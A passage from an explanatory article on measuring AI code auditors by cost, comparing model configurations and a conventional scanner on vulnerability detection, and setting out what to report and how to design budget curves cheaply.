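Spending more on a stronger model increased the number of vulnerabilities matched in one tool but not in another. In Claude Code, Opus 5 at extra-high effort cost 4.2 times as much as Sonnet 5 and matched 12 more vulnerabilities. In the other tool, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and matched 11 fewer.

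The first result depends heavily on the two-line rule. GPT-5.6 Sol often reported the start of the right function instead of the dangerous line inside it. With a tolerance of ten lines, Sol would have matched 71 vulnerabilities and Luna 61, so Luna would no longer dominate it. A developer who reads the whole function may prefer the looser rule.

The frontier also depends on which options the researchers tried. In a later run on 19 of the applications, they replaced Claude Code's built-in review command with a plain request to audit the code. Opus 5 then matched 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, compared with 83 for the built-in command, at 0.63 times the cost. On those applications, the plain request dominates the most successful configuration in the table.

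This comparison also leaves out repeated passes of Sonnet 5. Four passes would cost slightly less than one run of Opus 5. In *HoF-Bench*, four passes found at least 12 more vulnerabilities than one pass did, and Opus 5 added 12 here. *HoF-Bench* used different models and flaws, so its result is only a reason to test repeated passes of Sonnet 5. In this comparison, each configuration ran once per application, and Tal and colleagues cite research in which an agent's token use on the same task varied by up to 30 times.

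A change of resource can change the frontier completely. Snyk's scanner matched 89 vulnerabilities in 8 minutes, while the AI configurations scored by the same rule took at least 2.4 hours and matched no more than 85. Measured by time, it dominates all of them. But it produced 425 reports, compared with 114 for Opus 5 at extra-high effort, so it isn't the obvious choice for a team that is short of reviewers. (Many of the extra reports concern problems outside the benchmark, such as passwords written into the code, and may be correct.)

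Combining different auditors can also find more flaws for less money than using a single one. In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. However, a lead of five out of 95 could disappear on a new set of flaws.

### Beyond the tested budgets

A curve doesn't reliably predict detection at budgets outside the tested range. One auditor from the earlier cases finds each of 80 faults out of 100 with probability 0.5 per pass and never finds the other 20. A second auditor finds each of 70 faults with probability 0.53 per pass and each of the other 30 with probability 0.1.

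| Faults found on average | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Second auditor | 40 | 60 | 71 | 90 | 99.8 |

No realistic experiment with three passes could distinguish these two, but after 50 passes the first has missed 20 faults and the second almost none. Fitting a smooth curve to the first three points doesn't help, because the difference depends on faults that the auditor has rarely or never found so far.

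Gemini's results in *Claw-Eval* show the same danger with real data. From low to medium effort, its output grew by about a fifth and its score rose by 1.9 points. A straight line through those two results, with output tokens on a logarithmic scale, predicts a score of about 42% at high effort, but the actual score was 55.9%.

Going below the tested budget range is also risky, because an agent that reads the whole program first may run out of money before it tests anything.

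### What to report

This table lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison of auditors, filled in for the original example of A and B. The false-alarm rate and the $30 per report come from the later version.

| Item | Reason | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date of the model, tools and instructions | Providers change their models, and a different prompt can change the result | Unknown | Unknown |
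| Material searched | One function is much easier to search than a whole program | A codebase with 100 planted faults, size unknown | The same |
| Budget cap | It is the part of the budget that a user chooses | Unknown | Unknown |
| Actual spending, with its spread across runs | An average can hide runs that stopped early or failed | $10 in one run, spread unknown | $30 for ten passes, spread unknown |
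| Tokens by role and type | Helper models and cached text can change the comparison | 2 million, breakdown unknown | 20 million, breakdown unknown |
| Prices used | Readers can recalculate the cost when prices change | Unknown, $5 per million tokens on average | Unknown, $1.50 per million tokens on average |
| Wall-clock time and parallel runs | Parallel runs shorten the wait but not the work | 1 hour, one run | Half an hour, ten runs |
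| Passes and the rule for combining them | Pooling raises both detections and false alarms | 1 | 10, and one pass is enough to count a fault |
| Reviewer time | Checking reports can cost more than the tokens | Time unknown, about $1,800 for 60 reports | Unknown |
| Detection rates at several budgets, with 95% intervals | One rate can't show whether the curves cross | 40% at $10 (31–50%), otherwise unknown | 60% at $30 (50–69%), otherwise unknown |
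| False-alarm rates at the same budgets, with intervals | An auditor can find more faults by flagging more code | 2% at $10, interval unknown | Unknown |
| Run logs | Other researchers can recount the results at lower budgets | Unknown | Unknown |

The intervals for the detection rates treat the 100 faults as a random sample and do not include the variation between runs. The logs should record which faults each pass reported, which clean items it flagged, and how much it had spent by then.

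### The cheapest adequate design

Measuring full curves can be expensive. The main Snyk experiment ran each configuration once per application, at a single setting, and its known costs came to $1,594. Five runs at each of four budgets would cost about $32,000 at the same average cost per run, and someone would also have to judge the extra reports.

Evaluators can avoid much of this work by running only the largest budget. With repeated passes, the formula above then gives the result for every smaller number of passes. The same approach works for an answer-length limit, provided the model doesn't know about the limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson, for example, could have run each question once at 4,096 tokens and counted the answers that finished within each lower limit.

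The missing evidence for Auditors A and B is quite cheap to collect. B has already made ten passes, so if its logs record the faults found in each pass, the evaluator can plot its detection curve from one pass to ten. A needs only two more passes, which cost $20. The evaluator could then compare the auditors at $10, $20 and $30, and at the token budgets of one, two and three passes. The evaluator should use the logged cost of each of B's passes instead of assuming $3, because the first pass's cost may include storing text that later passes reused.

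For an agent that makes one long run, the evaluator can instead replay several runs made at the highest cap of interest, then check the replay against a few real runs at a low cap. Three budgets are a sensible minimum, because two can't show whether a curve bends. Each budget should have enough repeated runs to show how much the results vary.

Planting fewer faults is usually a poor way to save money, because it makes the measured detection rate less precise. A detection rate of 40% has a confidence interval of 31% to 50% with 100 faults, but 23% to 59% with 25. It's better to drop the weaker configurations after a first run and spend the money on repeated runs of the leading ones.

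Some decisions don't need a curve. A company with a fixed budget of $30 per scan only needs to know what each auditor finds for $30, including when the cheaper ones are run repeatedly. A user choosing between two tested options also doesn't need a curve if one dominates the other, its false alarms are no worse, and the difference is too large to be chance.
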